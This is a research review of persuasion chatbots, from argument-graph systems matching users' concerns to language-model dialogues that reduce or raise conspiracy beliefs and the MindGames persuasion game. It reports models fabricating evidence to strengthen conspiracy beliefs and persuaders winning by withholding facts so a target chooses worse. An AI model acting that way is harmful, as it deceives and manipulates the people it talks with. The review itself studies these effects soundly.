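Hadoux and Hunter (2019), in *Comfort or safety?*, label each argument with the concerns it addresses or raises. "Cycling will improve your health" addresses a concern about health, while a warning about breathing exhaust fumes raises one. Both arguments get the label "health" because the labels don't distinguish good effects from bad ones.

Formally, each argument A has a set of concerns, Con(A), and each person ranks the concerns by preference. Suppose a doctor wants a student who finds sport boring to take it up. The doctor could say that sport will help her study or make friends. Both may be true, but if she ranks a good degree above her social life, the program should choose the argument about studying.

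The program also needs a record of which arguments counter which, and this is stored in an argument graph. Each point in the graph is an argument, and an arrow runs from each counterargument to the argument it counters. Logicians use such graphs to work out which arguments still hold once all the counterarguments are considered. The UCL team used them only to look up possible replies, because people can have their arguments refuted and still not change their minds.

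### Collecting and labelling arguments

The team needed to fill a graph with the reasons that ordinary people give. *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) collected them with a chatbot that had almost no information about its subject. The chatbot asked women who did little exercise why they didn't do more, and asked them to expand on any answer shorter than 12 words. It then asked what they would advise a friend with the same problem, and why they weren't following that advice themselves. This produced 284 pairs of arguments and counterarguments.

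The method requires few resources, but it collects advice that has already failed to persuade the person giving it. One student who was too busy and tired from university work suggested joining a sports team with a friend. Other students gave this the lowest approval of any counterargument in their group. For later topics, the team also collected counterarguments from other people, such as vegetarians when the subject was meat.

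The 2018 study also introduced the rule behind the later chatbots, although it used the word "value" instead of "concern". The rule is that a suitable counterargument appeals to the same value as the argument it answers. If a mother says she has no time to exercise because she looks after her children, a suitable reply would be to suggest taking them roller-skating, which respects her concern for her family. Praising exercise for its effect on her heart would not address that concern.

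This works only if people agree on what concern an argument expresses. When Chalaguine and colleagues asked women to choose one of eight values for each argument, an average of 66% chose the same one. Agreement rose to 83% when the researchers merged similar values, such as comfort, relaxation and fun. A classifier, a program that learns from examples to assign labels, matched the most popular choice for 49% of new arguments with the eight values and 77% with the merged ones.

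The researchers compare these figures with random guessing, which would be correct 12.5% and 33% of the time. Random guessing is too easy a standard because some values were much more common than others. Always guessing the most common merged value in each group of women would have been correct about two-thirds of the time. The classifier did better than that, but not by much.

### From an objection to a reply

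*A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns* (Chalaguine and Hunter, 2020) describes a chatbot that carries out the whole process. It defended university tuition fees in the UK, using a graph built from 1,288 arguments. For example, someone might type, "Students shouldn't have to pay for this, the state should."

1. **Find the closest argument.** The chatbot compares the sentence with the arguments in its graph using cosine similarity, which measures how alike two texts are after software has turned them into lists of numbers. The best match is "It should be the government's job to fund universities."
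2. **Detect the concern.** A classifier chooses among student finance, government finance, employment, free education and fairness. It has learned from arguments that contain telltale words, such as "tax" or "loan", and here it predicts government finance.
3. **Look up the replies.** The chatbot finds the counterarguments to the matched argument. One is that the government would have to raise taxes for everyone, including people who don't go to university. Another, invented here for illustration, might be that graduates find better jobs.
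4. **Choose a reply on the same concern.** The first counterargument is about government finance and the second about employment, so the chatbot replies with the first.

If the chatbot finds no match, or no counterargument for the right concern, it uses one of seven general arguments for fees. The team had asked people to vote for the best of these.

The chatbot can answer the wrong concern even when every step works as designed. The classifier learns which words go with a concern, but people can use the same words for different reasons. For example, someone who mentions the government may care about the principle that education is a public good and have no interest in tax.

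### Does matching the concern help?

The team first tested concern matching with a simpler chatbot about eating less meat, in *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2019). The chatbot asked people whether they worried more about their health or about the environment and animals, then gave them 12 arguments on the concern they chose. A comparison chatbot asked the same question but gave everyone six arguments on each concern. Neither chatbot could understand what people typed, so they couldn't answer people's own reasons for eating meat.

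Before and after the chat, participants said whether they would consider eating less meat, on a five-step scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would". The researchers tested two versions of each chatbot. The second version responded to agreement by asking, "Why do you eat meat then?", which many people found irritating.

In the tuition-fee experiment, the comparison chatbot chose at random among the counterarguments to what the person had said. People rated their support for fees on a five-point scale. The table shows the results for both topics, and 50 people talked to each chatbot.

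| Experiment | Chatbot | Moved towards its goal | Moved away | Average change (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, first version | Matched concern | 28 | 0 | 0.64 |
| | Mixed concerns | 12 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Meat, second version | Matched concern | 22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| | Mixed concerns | 8 | 7 | 0.10 |
| Tuition fees | Matched concern | 23 | 1 | 0.62 |
| | Random counterargument | 4 | 5 | 0.00 |

Across the two meat experiments, half of the people who heard only about their own concern became more willing to eat less meat, compared with a fifth of those who heard about both. The 95% interval for the difference is about 17 to 43 percentage points.

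The mixed chatbot is also a fairer comparison than one that talks only about the wrong concern. It resembles the general message in the earlier invented example about meat, which covered both health and the environment and did almost as well as a perfect match. The mixed chatbot did less than a third as well as a perfect match. One reason may be that the chatbots had a fixed number of arguments, so covering both concerns left room for only half as many relevant ones. People may also lose patience when six of the 12 arguments are irrelevant.

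In the first version, people rejected about 3.5 of the 12 arguments on average, whichever chatbot they talked to. The arguments about the other concern were apparently no harder to believe, but they did less to change people's intentions. For example, a meat eater can accept that cattle farming destroys forests and still plan to eat beef. This difference between accepting an argument and acting on it is probably the most useful idea in the UCL work, because a persuader that checks only whether people accept its claims would miss it.

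The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The study measured what people said they would consider immediately after the chat, not what they ate. Everyone had also just said which concern mattered more to them, so someone who chose health and then heard 12 arguments about health may have felt that the consistent answer was to consider eating less meat.

The tuition-fee result is harder to interpret. Both chatbots tried to answer what the person had said, so the experiment should show what matching the concern adds. Thirty-one people found all the matched chatbot's arguments relevant, compared with 21 for the other chatbot. But its users were no more likely to feel understood, and slightly fewer thought it had addressed all their points.

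On average, seven of the chatbot's 12 arguments in a chat were general defaults, so it is surprising that choosing the other five more carefully could make such a difference. The matched chatbot also used defaults in one extra case, when no counterargument fitted the concern. Some of its advantage may have come from replacing weak counterarguments with defaults, which people had voted for. A better comparison would be a chatbot that always gave the strongest available counterargument, regardless of which concern it addressed.

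Hadoux and Hunter tested the idea on cycling to work, with 51 arguments and eight types of concern. To avoid asking people many questions, they trained a program that used a short personality test and demographic information to predict which concerns a person would rank higher. Fifty people talked to a chatbot that used these predictions to choose counterarguments, and 49 talked to one that chose them at random. Hadoux and Hunter report that the first chatbot was more persuasive.

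### Planning ahead with beliefs and concerns

A person's concerns only partly determine how they react to an argument. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) therefore model beliefs separately in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* and use two examples to show why.

In the first, an adviser wants a student to join a stop-smoking programme. The student worries about anxiety and weight, but the adviser doesn't know what the student believes will happen if he quits. He may expect to eat too little without cigarettes and lose weight, or to eat too much and gain it. His concerns are the same in both cases, but each belief calls for a different reply.

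In the second example, a fundraiser for a hospital stops someone who looks like a professor. The fundraiser can say that donations will pay for cancer research or for hearing equipment. The passer-by would believe either claim, but a professor probably cares more about research, so the claims differ in how well they match the person's concerns.

To build the two models, the researchers wrote 146 arguments about tuition fees and recruited people online. Eighty people rated how much they believed each argument, at least 40 labelled its concerns, and another 110 ranked the concerns by importance. The average ranking put education first and government finances last. The tax argument in the previous example would therefore be a poor opening for most people, even if it suits someone who has brought up the government.

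The system scores a possible dialogue with a reward function:

reward = concern score × predicted belief in the persuasion goal

The persuasion goal is the claim the system is meant to persuade the person to accept. For each of its replies, the system estimates what share of people would have preferred the other concerns it could have addressed. The concern score is 1 minus the average of these shares. If the average is 25%, the concern score is 0.75, and with a predicted belief of 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Because the system multiplies the two numbers, an argument scores well only if it both suits the person's concerns and convinces them.

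The model updates its predicted belief as the dialogue goes on. Suppose someone believes a claim to degree 0.8 and then considers a counterargument they believe to degree 0.6. The model lowers the predicted belief in the claim to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. If the system weakens the counterargument, the predicted belief recovers, but only to 0.71 in the researchers' worked example.

The best reply depends on what the person will say next, and there are far too many possible dialogues to check them all. The system instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also helped the program AlphaGo to play Go. It works by trying out possible continuations:

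1. Starting from the current point in the dialogue, the system picks a promising reply.
2. It simulates the person's answer. It draws at random which objections they believe, ranks these by belief and concern, and leaves some out because people don't always say everything they think.
3. It continues this imaginary dialogue to the end and calculates the reward.
4. It credits the result to the replies that led there, then starts again.

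After 1,000 simulations, the system gives the reply with the highest estimated reward. It then waits for the person's real answer and repeats the search from there. Each reply took between half a second and five seconds.

In the experiment, 126 people talked to this system and 119 talked to one that chose counterarguments at random. Both systems argued against the person's view of tuition fees, and people chose their objections from a menu. Participants rated their view before and after the conversation on a scale from −3 to 3.

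People moved an average of 0.162 points towards the planning system's goal and 0.139 points towards the random one's, or 2.7 and 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The planning system moved more people towards its goal than the random one did (51.6% compared with 48.7%), but it also moved more people away from it (41.3% compared with 37.0%).

Hadoux and colleagues' system changed people's views significantly (P = 0.018) and the random one didn't (P = 0.836), so they conclude that theirs was better. But they didn't test the difference between the systems, and a gap of 0.4 points on a 100-point scale is tiny.

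The second P-value is also odd, since people who talked to the random system moved towards its goal more often than away from it. This is probably because the test used the raw slider positions. Success meant moving opponents of fees one way and supporters the other, so successes in the two groups would partly cancel out. A test of movement towards the goal might well have shown a significant change with both systems.

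The elaborate system may have added so little because it had to predict people's concerns from their personality and background, whereas the chatbots about meat and tuition fees in the table took concerns from what people chose or wrote. This can't be the whole explanation, because the cycling experiment also relied on predictions. The random system may also have been a stronger baseline than it sounds, because it too answered objections that people had picked themselves.

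In dialogues where the system countered every objection, the random system moved people slightly more than the planning one, by 0.203 points compared with 0.165. In the remaining dialogues, the random system moved people by only 0.022 points, compared with 0.152 for the planning one. Leaving an objection unanswered may therefore weaken persuasion more than choosing a second-best answer does, but this evidence is only suggestive because the researchers didn't assign which people would have every objection countered.

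### When people choose which concerns to discuss

A larger experiment from outside the UCL group found no benefit from letting people choose which concerns to read about. Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, recruited 716 British adults who had said they were against the vaccines or neutral about them. The researchers wrote 20 short dialogues about five common worries, such as whether the vaccines were safe and whether companies had rushed them. Half the participants chose four dialogues to read, and the others read four that the software picked at random. Both groups saw about the same amount of text.

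The share of people who didn't intend to get vaccinated fell from 53% to 44% overall. The number of such people fell by 27 among those who chose and by 39 among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Attitudes also improved by similar amounts in both groups.

This conflicts with the meat experiment less than it seems to. Each random dialogue dealt with a different worry, so even people who had no choice read about four of the five worries. Giving people a choice could therefore add little. People may also choose a question out of curiosity, even if the answer wouldn't affect their decision.

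Brand and Stafford point to an earlier experiment on genetically modified food with a similar result. A chatbot that let people choose which counterarguments to read was no more persuasive than a page that showed all of them. If people have only a few common concerns about a subject and will read about each, a persuader can cover them all without finding out which one matters to a particular person. Finding out should help more when there are many concerns or little time.

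### What a language model changes

A language model can do all the steps in the tuition-fee example at once, working out what someone means, inferring the concern behind it and writing a new reply, without anyone having collected arguments on the subject. With the fixed graph, people in about one in six of the 2021 dialogues disagreed with the system but found none of their reasons on the menu. A language model can respond to those reasons and ask for them when someone gives none, although models don't always ask when a person's values are hidden.

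*Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) surveys chatbots that use formal models of argument. It acknowledges that language models now outperform these chatbots, but argues that the older approach gives a more transparent rationale for each reply. The tuition-fee chatbot could record the argument it matched, the concern it detected and the counterarguments it passed over. If it gave an irrelevant reply, a developer could check whether the matching, the classifier or the graph caused the error. A language model can also explain why it chose an argument, but it generates that explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not describe how the model produced the reply.

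A fixed stock also lets someone check every argument before a chatbot uses it. The UCL team didn't do this for the meat chatbot, selecting popular arguments without checking whether they were true. When a language model writes a new argument for each person, no one can check it beforehand.

Castagna and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. For example, a language model could interpret what the person says, select an argument from a graph that people have checked, and put it into natural language. The record would show which argument the model used, but not why it interpreted the person's words as it did.

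Such a combination would also be useful in experiments. Telling a language model to address someone's concern can change the length, tone and facts of its reply as well. With a fixed graph, researchers can use the same stock of arguments for everyone and change only the rule for choosing among them.

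## Conversations that answer a conspiracy believer's own reasons

Two people who believe that NASA faked the moon landings can have different reasons for believing it. One might think the flag in the photographs is waving in a wind, while the other might wonder why the sky has no stars. A leaflet about moon rocks would not address either person's reason.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories usually failed because "canned" rebuttals miss the evidence that a particular believer finds convincing. A popular alternative explanation was that such beliefs satisfy psychological needs, such as certainty or control, and that believers therefore ignore evidence against them. A language model can respond directly to whatever evidence a believer gives, while the UCL chatbots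 had to find a matching argument in a graph.

### From a stated belief to a rebuttal

The experiments followed these steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, in their own words, and the evidence or experiences that supported it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo restated the belief as a single sentence.
3. Participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analyzed only people who rated it at 50 or higher.
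4. The model received the person's rating and written account, with an instruction to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. Model and participant then exchanged three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic.
5. Participants rated the same sentence again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. The effect in the first experiment had not detectably faded two months later. Both effects are much larger than the 2.5 to 4 points in the American experiments on immigration and education. But people who believe a conspiracy theory start with a high level of belief, which leaves more room for it to fall, and evidence can contradict a claim about what happened more directly than it can contradict a policy preference.

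The exact figures call for some caution because in 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice of possible problems with a paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening criteria in the manuscript didn't match those in the published analysis, and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, the team posted a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It has before-and-after ratings from 2,044 people, and the reduction is still about 20% of their initial belief. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

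### Removing one ingredient at a time

The original experiments couldn't show why the conversations worked. People might have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, enjoyed a polite exchange or given in to the sheer volume of text. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 American believers, who started with an average belief of about 82 points, talked with GPT-4. The table shows how far belief fell in each version. The last column compares each version with the standard dialogue, adjusting for people's initial ratings, and a negative number means the version worked less well.

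| Version | What changed | Fall in belief (points) | Compared with the standard dialogue (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 | Reference |
| Open aim | People learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Debate | The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Informing | The model had to describe the evidence, not persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
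| Short replies | The model had to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Simpler statement | The sentence people rated left out their specific evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Earlier rating | People rated their belief before elaborating on their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| No facts | The model could not use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

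The two changes to the measurement matter because the original procedure might have exaggerated the effect. Suppose the sentence someone rates is "NASA faked the moon landings, as the waving flag shows." If the model explains that a rod held the flag out, the person could lower their rating because they no longer accept the flag as evidence, while still believing in the hoax. Writing at length about a belief might also change people's confidence in it before the model responds. Neither problem seems to explain the result, since belief fell about as far when the researchers simplified the statement or asked for the rating earlier.

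Only the ban on facts clearly weakened the dialogue. The model still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but it couldn't use counterevidence, alternative explanations or critical thinking, so it turned to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, the model used its first message to ask the person to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. The conversations averaged 0.7 specific empirical claims each, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

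The other comparisons are less conclusive than the table may suggest, because each could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points or more, which is over half of the standard effect. Telling people about the persuasive aim, for example, might make no difference or might reduce the effect by 6 points. The experiment is good evidence that the standard dialogue's effect didn't depend mainly on apparent neutrality, a friendly framing or long replies, but any of these could still contribute to it.

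The short replies had half as many words and about a third fewer factual claims, 18 per conversation instead of 26, with no sign of a smaller effect. More claims are therefore not always more persuasive, although the number of claims did predict persuasion in the British experiments with about 77,000 people.

Costello and colleagues also had a model rate how much the first message in each conversation used different persuasion strategies. When messages scored one standard deviation higher on factual rebuttal, belief fell 4.9 points more. For citing sources and experts, it fell 3.2 points more. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear relationship with belief change. These are correlations, and some theories may be easier to refute than others. A model that has strong evidence against a theory will probably use it, and that theory's believers may also be easier to persuade.

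### Evidence and tailoring disappeared together

In the no-facts version, the model received the same personal account as in the standard dialogue but could hardly use it. If someone believes the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave, a model that can't use counterevidence or offer another explanation can't answer that reason. Comparing the two versions therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effect of evidence from the effect of tailoring.

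The prompts differed in a second way. The standard prompt asked the model to persuade people "based on their reasoning", and the no-facts prompt left out those words. The ban on facts therefore removed most of the reply to the person's reasons along with most of the evidence, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Costello and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the features that the ban removed, including citations and precise claims.

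A model without facts could still tailor its replies to the emotions behind a belief, but belief fell by only 3.8 points when it did this alone. Some of that fall might have happened without any persuasion, because belief also fell by 1.4 points in the control group of the second experiment.

### One message instead of a conversation

That second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. Some participants had the standard three-round dialogue. Others read a single message. The model wrote it using the same information and almost the same prompt, with an added instruction not to end on a question. The control group talked about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs.

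Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue and 11.8 points after the single message. After adjustment for initial beliefs and the change in the control group, the message's effect was about 79% of the dialogue's (95% interval 58% to 101%). A single answer to the reasons people gave at the outset was therefore enough to produce most of the persuasion, without a model that adapts at each turn.

The dialogue's remaining advantage of 2.8 points may not be due to the interaction either, since three replies can include more evidence than one. People also dropped out of the dialogue more often (5.1%) than the single message (0.8%). When the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as unmoved, the advantage shrank to about 2.2 points. A message that takes a minute to read could easily be the better choice for reaching many people.

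What neither experiment included was a rebuttal written without the person's account. The prompts show that every version of the debunking, including the no-facts dialogue and the single message, began with that account and the person's rating. In the informing version, the model even had to address any claims the person made "in detail". The second experiment therefore fills only half of the table that a test of tailoring would need:

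| | Answers the person's reasons | Argues against the theory in general |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** | 14.6 points | Not tested |
| **Single message** | 11.8 points | Not tested |

Comparing the two rows suggests that interaction adds little. Only a comparison between the columns could show what tailoring adds, so its value is still unknown. A general rebuttal of the moon hoax that covered the flag, the stars and the radiation might have been just as persuasive.

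### A list of facts as the alternative

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) came closer to making this comparison in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment with 472 participants in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 participants after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked with a model that argued against their theory, some read a fixed list of the known facts, and others talked with the model about something else.

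In the Trump experiment, the dialogue reduced belief in people's own theories by 5.6 points more than the list did (95% interval 1.5 to 9.7). In the Kirk experiment, the difference was 6.5 points (3.4 to 9.5). The list reduced belief only slightly more than an unrelated conversation did, by about 1.4 points for Trump and 1.0 for Kirk, based on subtracting the published effects.

Unlike the dialogue, the list wasn't tailored or interactive, and it didn't try to persuade anyone. In *Just the Facts*, a single message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect. If the same were true here, a single message would still have beaten the list by roughly 4 points in the Trump experiment and 5 in the Kirk one. An explicit aim to persuade also didn't seem to matter much in *Just the Facts*. Tailoring could explain the remaining gap.

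But a list of facts about a shooting doesn't rebut the idea of a cover-up, and someone who suspects one may find nothing relevant in everything known about the gunman. In *Just the Facts*, even the model that only informed people discussed which claims for the theory were true or false. A fair general message would make the strongest case against the cover-up without being tailored to a particular reader's reasons for believing in it.

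The Trump experiment also suggests that debunking may not require much counterevidence. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the model relied less on facts and logic than in conversations about older theories. It more often stressed what was still unknown, asked people what evidence would change their minds and pointed them to reliable sources. Belief still fell by 7 points more than in the control group. That is about half the effect of the standard dialogue in the second *Just the Facts* experiment, although the two experiments also differed in their participants, models and theories.

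To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers could have a model write its best rebuttal of each common theory and show it to everyone who names that theory. They could also show some people a rebuttal that the model wrote for another believer in the same theory, much as the donation experiments used false profiles. If the person who asked about the stars changed their belief just as much after reading about the flag, answering their own reason would have added no persuasive effect. Costello and colleagues include personalization among the features that future experiments should vary.

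Until someone does this, we have only indirect evidence, and it is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, people whose belief had fallen mostly said they were persuaded by facts and logic that addressed their claims. But none of them had seen a general rebuttal, so they couldn't say whether one would have worked as well.

The dialogue moved people less if they had found earlier counterarguments weak, by 3.5 points for each standard deviation on that question. If canned rebuttals had failed because they missed people's reasons, these people should have benefited most from a tailored one. Costello and colleagues didn't plan this analysis, and it was one of many, so it isn't strong evidence against tailoring. Perhaps people who dismiss one argument tend to dismiss the next. In the first of the 2024 experiments, belief in a set of 15 common conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points among people who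 had discussed only their own theory with the model, so at least a little of the persuasion apparently didn't depend on answering the reasons for a particular belief.

### Relevant evidence and personal traits

The conspiracy experiments tailored messages to people's reasons, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts tailored them to people's profiles. In *Just the Facts*, participants reported their age, education, religion and party before the conversation, but the model received only what they believed, how strongly they believed it and why.

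A reply to a stated reason is specific to the reason, not to the person. If a young Democrat and an old Republican both ask about the flag on the moon, the right answer for both is that a rod held it out. Two retired Baptist teachers with identical profiles need different answers if they have different reasons for believing the moon landing was a hoax.

A good answer to a common reason can be reused, as Brand and Stafford's dialogues about vaccines were. A language model is more useful when the reasons, or the theories themselves, are rare. When the researchers sorted the descriptions from a related set of experiments by topic, about 47% fitted none of the 18 main groups. There are probably no leaflets about most of those beliefs. In such cases, a model may help mainly by producing any competent rebuttal, and answering the individual's reasons may matter less.

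The dialogue's effect in the second *Just the Facts* experiment didn't differ significantly by age, education, religiosity or party. This suggests that the same kind of evidence may work on different people, but tailoring arguments to these traits could still help. A religious believer and an atheist might move equally far on average and still respond best to different arguments. The Reddit experiment tested this more directly by adding a profile to the reasons the model could already read, and found no clear gain.

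The reasons people give for a belief may not be what sustains it. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, use transcripts of the 2024 conversations to show how people resisted the model. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another didn't accept official government sources as proof of transparency. A model that answers such a person with more official evidence addresses the argument but misses the distrust behind it, which the UCL work would call the concern.

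Wardle and colleagues argue that researchers should study what people think the chatbot is and whose interests they believe it serves, which ratings before and after a conversation don't measure. Costello and colleagues measured one part of this, trust in AI. In the combined data from three experiments, the effect was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point trust scale. People with fairly low trust still moved nearly 11 points more than the control group, so the method still works on people who distrust AI, though less well. Distrust of the institutions that the AI cites may be a harder problem.

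### The same method can strengthen a conspiracy belief

A model that can find evidence against someone's reasons can also find, or invent, evidence for them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, with ratings between 25 and 75. Participants again described the theory in their own words, which became the first message of the conversation. The researchers then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. The model could make up evidence in the first two experiments, but in the third it had to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

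| Model | People | Change when promoting the theory | Change when debunking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When permitted to lie, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it. One participant's confidence that the government used aircraft trails to control people's behavior rose from 49% to 99% after the standard model supplied fabricated evidence. People in these conversations are evidently persuaded by material that looks like relevant evidence, since they have little chance to check it as they read. *Just the Facts* therefore shows that people respond to evidence, but not that they can tell good evidence from bad.

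The instruction to be accurate reduced the promoting effect by more than 60% and left the debunking effect almost unchanged. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it once it started listing true facts. Belief fell by an average of 14 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it was only about two-thirds as persuasive as it was without the instruction. A rough calculation suggests each of these changes accounts for about half of the reduction.

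The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment instead of randomly assigning them to a model with or without the accuracy instruction. Participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. Comparing the two experiments is therefore less reliable than comparing groups within one, although the debunking effect was stable across experiments, which suggests that the people in the third weren't simply harder to persuade.

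Accuracy didn't remove the danger completely, because a model can still mislead with true statements by leaving out context or placing suspicious facts side by side. If it also has a description of what already troubles a person, it can choose the true facts most likely to strengthen the suspicion. Nobody has tested whether this tailoring makes misleading arguments more persuasive, since both the promoting and the debunking models started from the person's own description.

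In a fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked with one of four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. The same request can have opposite effects depending on how a developer has trained its model.

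In the first experiment, after the AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied and had another model rebut its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. The correction was very specific, because the second model had the full transcript of what the participant had just read. But the admission that the AI might have lied may have caused much of the drop, and people misled by a chatbot outside an experiment are unlikely to get such an admission or correction within minutes.

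## A persuasion game in which the target's knowledge and values are hidden

In the conspiracy experiments, the model received people's reasons for their beliefs before the conversation began. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to find out this kind of information for itself. The UCL chatbots used a classifier to detect concerns in what people typed, but they couldn't identify what other information they needed. A language model can ask about anything, though it may not do so. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, built a game called MindGames to test whether models ask questions and can use the answers.

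### How the game works

The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three attributes, such as public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five. The persuader sends eight messages of up to 300 characters each, and human persuaders earn $1 for winning.

The target scores each proposal by adding 1 for each known effect it likes and subtracting 1 for each one it dislikes. Unknown effects count as 0. The target chooses the proposal with the highest score and keeps its earlier choice in a tie.

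The table below is based on the researchers' example about AI policy, with some effects chosen for illustration. The persuader wants the target to choose A, and the target likes all three attributes. Brackets mark the facts the target doesn't know.

| Proposal | Safety | Development speed | Public trust | Total at first | Total with all facts | Total after two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
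| A | 0 | [+1] | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| B | 0 | [+1] | [+1] | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| C | [−1] | +1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

The target prefers C at first, but would prefer B if it learned everything. To win, the persuader has to reveal that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, without revealing B's advantages. Revealing just one of these facts produces a tie, which leaves the target with C.

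Every game has this structure, so a persuader that reveals everything always loses. When the persuader wins, the target has made a worse choice than it would have made with all the facts.

A persuader could still win by luck. If it reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of revealing neither of the two facts that help the rival proposal. The term in brackets is the chance that both helpful facts come up among the remaining seven. The result peaks at 7.5% when n is 6. In the experiments with a bot, the researchers compared success rates with a slightly stricter baseline of 10%.

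### Planning theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what others believe and want. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone else moves the marble to a box. The test-taker must predict where Sally will look for it when she returns. Language models often answer such questions correctly, but they could do so with a rule of thumb, such as "people look where they last saw something". The test-taker also plays no part in the scene and only has to make a prediction about it.

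Planning theory of mind means working out what another agent knows and wants, and using that to change what the agent does. MindGames tests this in two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and values, and can win with a single well-chosen message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask questions such as "What do you know about the proposals?" and "Which attributes do you like?"

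The researchers varied the targets' values at random, so one target may like public trust and the next may dislike it. Guessing from what people usually want, as a model does with a demographic profile, therefore doesn't work.

### A bot that answers only when asked

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always followed the scoring rule. GPT-4o classified each message by whether it revealed facts or asked questions, and the bot gave a scripted reply. The bot answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and appeals to emotion or authority had no effect on it.

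In the study, 124 people played 202 hidden games and 199 revealed ones. They won 29% of the hidden games, 11 percentage points more than OpenAI's o1-preview. In the revealed games, the model won 78% and people only 22%. People's results varied widely, with some winning every game they played and others winning none.

In February 2026, the team published a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). They had o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, play the bot about 200 times in each condition, and added two experiments with human targets. The table shows how often each persuader won.

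| Target | Persuader | Revealed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 22% | 29% |
| | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People playing a role | People | 35% | 34% |
| | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| People with their own views | People | 54% | 37% |
| | o3 | 94% | 43% |

o3 was excellent at persuading the bot when the bot's knowledge and values were visible, but no better than chance when they were hidden. People did moderately well in both conditions.

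In the hidden games, o3 asked about 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people, but it revealed 5.3 facts, compared with 2.5 for people. In one sample game, it made three sales pitches before asking what the bot liked. By then it had praised proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust, both of which the bot disliked. In the 2025 study, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people revealed 0.5. Asking late is much less useful because a persuader can't take back the facts it has already revealed.

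### People as targets

The second experiment used people instead of the bot as targets. The researchers gave each target a set of values and facts, and paid them to choose the best option. The 152 participants, playing as persuaders or targets, produced 184 usable games. When the targets' values and knowledge were hidden, o3 won 51% of its games and human persuaders won 34%, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.10). When this information was revealed, o3 did significantly better than human persuaders.

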